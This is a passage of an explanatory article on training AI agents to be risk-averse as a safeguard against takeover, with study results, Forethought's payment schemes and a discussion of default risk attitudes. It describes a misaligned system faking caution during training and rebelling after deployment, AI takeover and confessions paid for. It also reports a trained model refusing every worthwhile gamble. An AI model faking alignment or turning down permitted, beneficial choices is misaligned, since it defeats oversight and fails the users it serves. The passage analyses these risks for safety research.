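The training clearly carried over to larger stakes, but a 70% rate of cautious choices is too low for a safeguard. A system facing ten independent choices of this kind would have only about a 3% chance of choosing cautiously every time. The choices also involved imaginary money. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method is not yet reliable enough.

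In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) taught models a general character instead of showing them gambles. They wrote short first-person descriptions of a risk-averse agent, with an α of 0.01. They then trained the model, without showing it a description, to answer more like a copy of itself that could see one. The training questions were open-ended dilemmas, such as whether to leave a stable job for a better-paid but less secure one.

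The table shows how often each model chose the option that matched the target at stakes from medium to astronomical. The figures for the trained models are for the best of twelve descriptions, so they somewhat overstate performance.

| Model | Before training | After training | With the description in its prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 44% | 54% | 85% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19% | 39% | 86% |
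| Gemma-4-12B | 10% | 86% | 87% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 14% | 91% | 88% |

Training worked well on the two Gemma models and much less well on the Qwen models. Putting the description in the prompt worked on all four, but an operator who wants more risk can delete it.

The most successful model, the trained Gemma-4-31B, was also the most over-cautious, even though its description included the trait "I am risk-averse, not timid". On 64 questions where taking a good gamble was the right choice, it refused every time, while the untrained version always accepted. When asked how much of a budget to put into a good gamble, the trained model typically answered 0%, although the right answer for an agent with its target α was usually around 13%.

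Training also made the models more likely to prefer a smaller reward now to a larger one later. Qwen3.8-27B chose the smaller reward 33% of the time before training and an average of 72% after. Some of this increase may be unrelated to risk, since training the same model to play the keeper of a small-town mineral museum raised the rate to 53%. The side effect is unwelcome because the hope of future earnings helps keep borrowers from gambling. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed.

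### Can a cautious agent still be useful?

An agent that refuses every good risk is of little use to a business. Training models to behave well, which made Mistral 7B more cautious in the experiment described earlier, seems to have the same effect more widely. In *AI as Decision-Maker*, Ouyang, Yun and Zheng (2025) found across 50 models that a 10% rise in a model's ethics score went with a 2–8% fall in its appetite for risk, which could mean passing up worthwhile investments.

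Forethought replies that its agents would be risk-averse only about their own resources. It compares them to hedge fund traders, who are cautious with their own savings but whose pay encourages them to take more risk with the fund's money.

Dhoot and colleagues made the same distinction in their descriptions, and one model seems to have learned it. After training, the best version of Gemma-4-31B chose the cautious option 81% of the time when its own computing time was at stake, up from 23%. When a user's money was at stake, it did so 26% of the time, up from 21%. Gemma-4-12B learned the distinction less well, and chose the cautious option with a user's money 57% of the time, up from 23%.

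An operator could use pay to control the agent's attitude to the operator's money. Suppose the operator in the borrowing example offers the agent a $1 bonus, and each dollar left after repaying the loan raises the agent's chance of getting it by one percentage point. The safe project gives the agent a 14% chance of the bonus, and the risky one gives it a 20% chance on average. The agent picks the risky project however risk-averse it is, because that project gives it a higher chance of the same bonus.

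If each dollar that the whole project returned added half a percentage point instead, the safe project would give a 52% chance and the risky one 47.5%. The agent would then choose the safe one. Paying agents in this way can make them useful, but it also lets the operator choose the gamble that harms the lender. (It also assumes that the agent cares about being paid.)

Pay is harder to use when nobody can yet judge the work, as with some safety research. Forethought suggests paying later, once people can evaluate it. If evaluation took five years, the $394 would become about $633. But a model that had learned to prefer smaller, earlier rewards might not respond to a promise of later payment.

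### Will the caution last, and will anyone see trouble coming?

Developers cannot safely test how a system would behave if it had a real chance to take over. A misaligned system might also pretend to be risk-averse during training to avoid changes to its goals, and then rebel after deployment.

Forethought acknowledges both problems but thinks risk aversion is easier to teach than most goals. The developer can check each choice against a formula, and many values of α would make a deal possible. A model might also learn caution before it is capable of pretending. In one experiment that Forethought cites, 32 examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. This suggests that models can learn the behaviour quickly, but not that they would stay cautious when tempted by far more than anything offered in training. Forethought therefore presents risk aversion as an extra safeguard,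 to use alongside monitoring and attempts to give systems good goals.

Another objection, from a reader of Forethought's newsletter, is that if weaker misaligned systems cooperate, people may get no early warning, and the first system to rebel may be one that nobody can stop. MacAskill replied that a system could provide convincing evidence of its misalignment in exchange for payment, which would warn people without the damage of a rebellion.

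This reply depends on developers having a way to check what a system tells them, since a system that earns money by confessing has a reason to confess falsely. They would also have to make the offer and take the answer seriously, whereas a failed rebellion would be hard to ignore.

### Whose attitude to risk should an agent have?

An agent that manages someone else's money has some attitude to risk, even if nobody chose it. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked in 2024 whether agents should follow their users' attitudes or a cautious default.

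It makes sense for an agent to follow the user's risk preferences when the user bears the losses. A user with $100 to spare may enjoy a long shot, but an agent should not take one for a user who needs that $100 for rent. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* suggests a practical way to serve both.

This 2026 paper describes how to train one model to act at different levels of risk, so that a developer doesn't need a separate model for each kind of user.

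The case for following the user is weaker when someone else bears part of the loss, as in the borrowing example. One solution is to let users decide how much risk to take with their own money, but have the agent count everyone else's losses in full. A user who put up the whole $100 could still choose the risky project for fun, but if the user had borrowed $90, the agent would have to count the lender's $30 loss.

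Agents still need a default attitude to risk for users who never state a preference. A cautious default limits the damage if the agent has misjudged the odds, but it can lower the user's average return. If a user could have either $40 for certain or a 50% chance of $100, the cautious choice gives up $10 on average.

The developer may want a bolder default than its users do. Suppose 1,000 users each face that choice, all of them would prefer the certain $40, and the developer takes 10% of their profits. If every agent plays safe, the developer earns $4,000. If they all gamble and the results are independent, it earns about $5,000, and the chance that it earns less than $4,000 is below one in a billion. About 500 users end up with nothing, but the developer hardly notices the risk. (A developer that expected those users to sue or leave might prefer caution after all.)

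An operator who owns all 1,000 accounts has a better reason to gamble, because the winnings from some accounts make up for the others. But an agent that applied CARA with an α of 0.01 to the combined money would value the 1,000 gambles at $37,990 and take the certain $40,000, even though gambling would almost certainly bring in more. The resistance to repeated gambles that Forethought wants in a potentially dangerous system would cost this operator about $10,000 on average.

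Gambling makes sense for this operator only if the agents' results are independent. If all 1,000 agents buy the same token, the operator has a 50% chance of making $100,000 and a 50% chance of making nothing.
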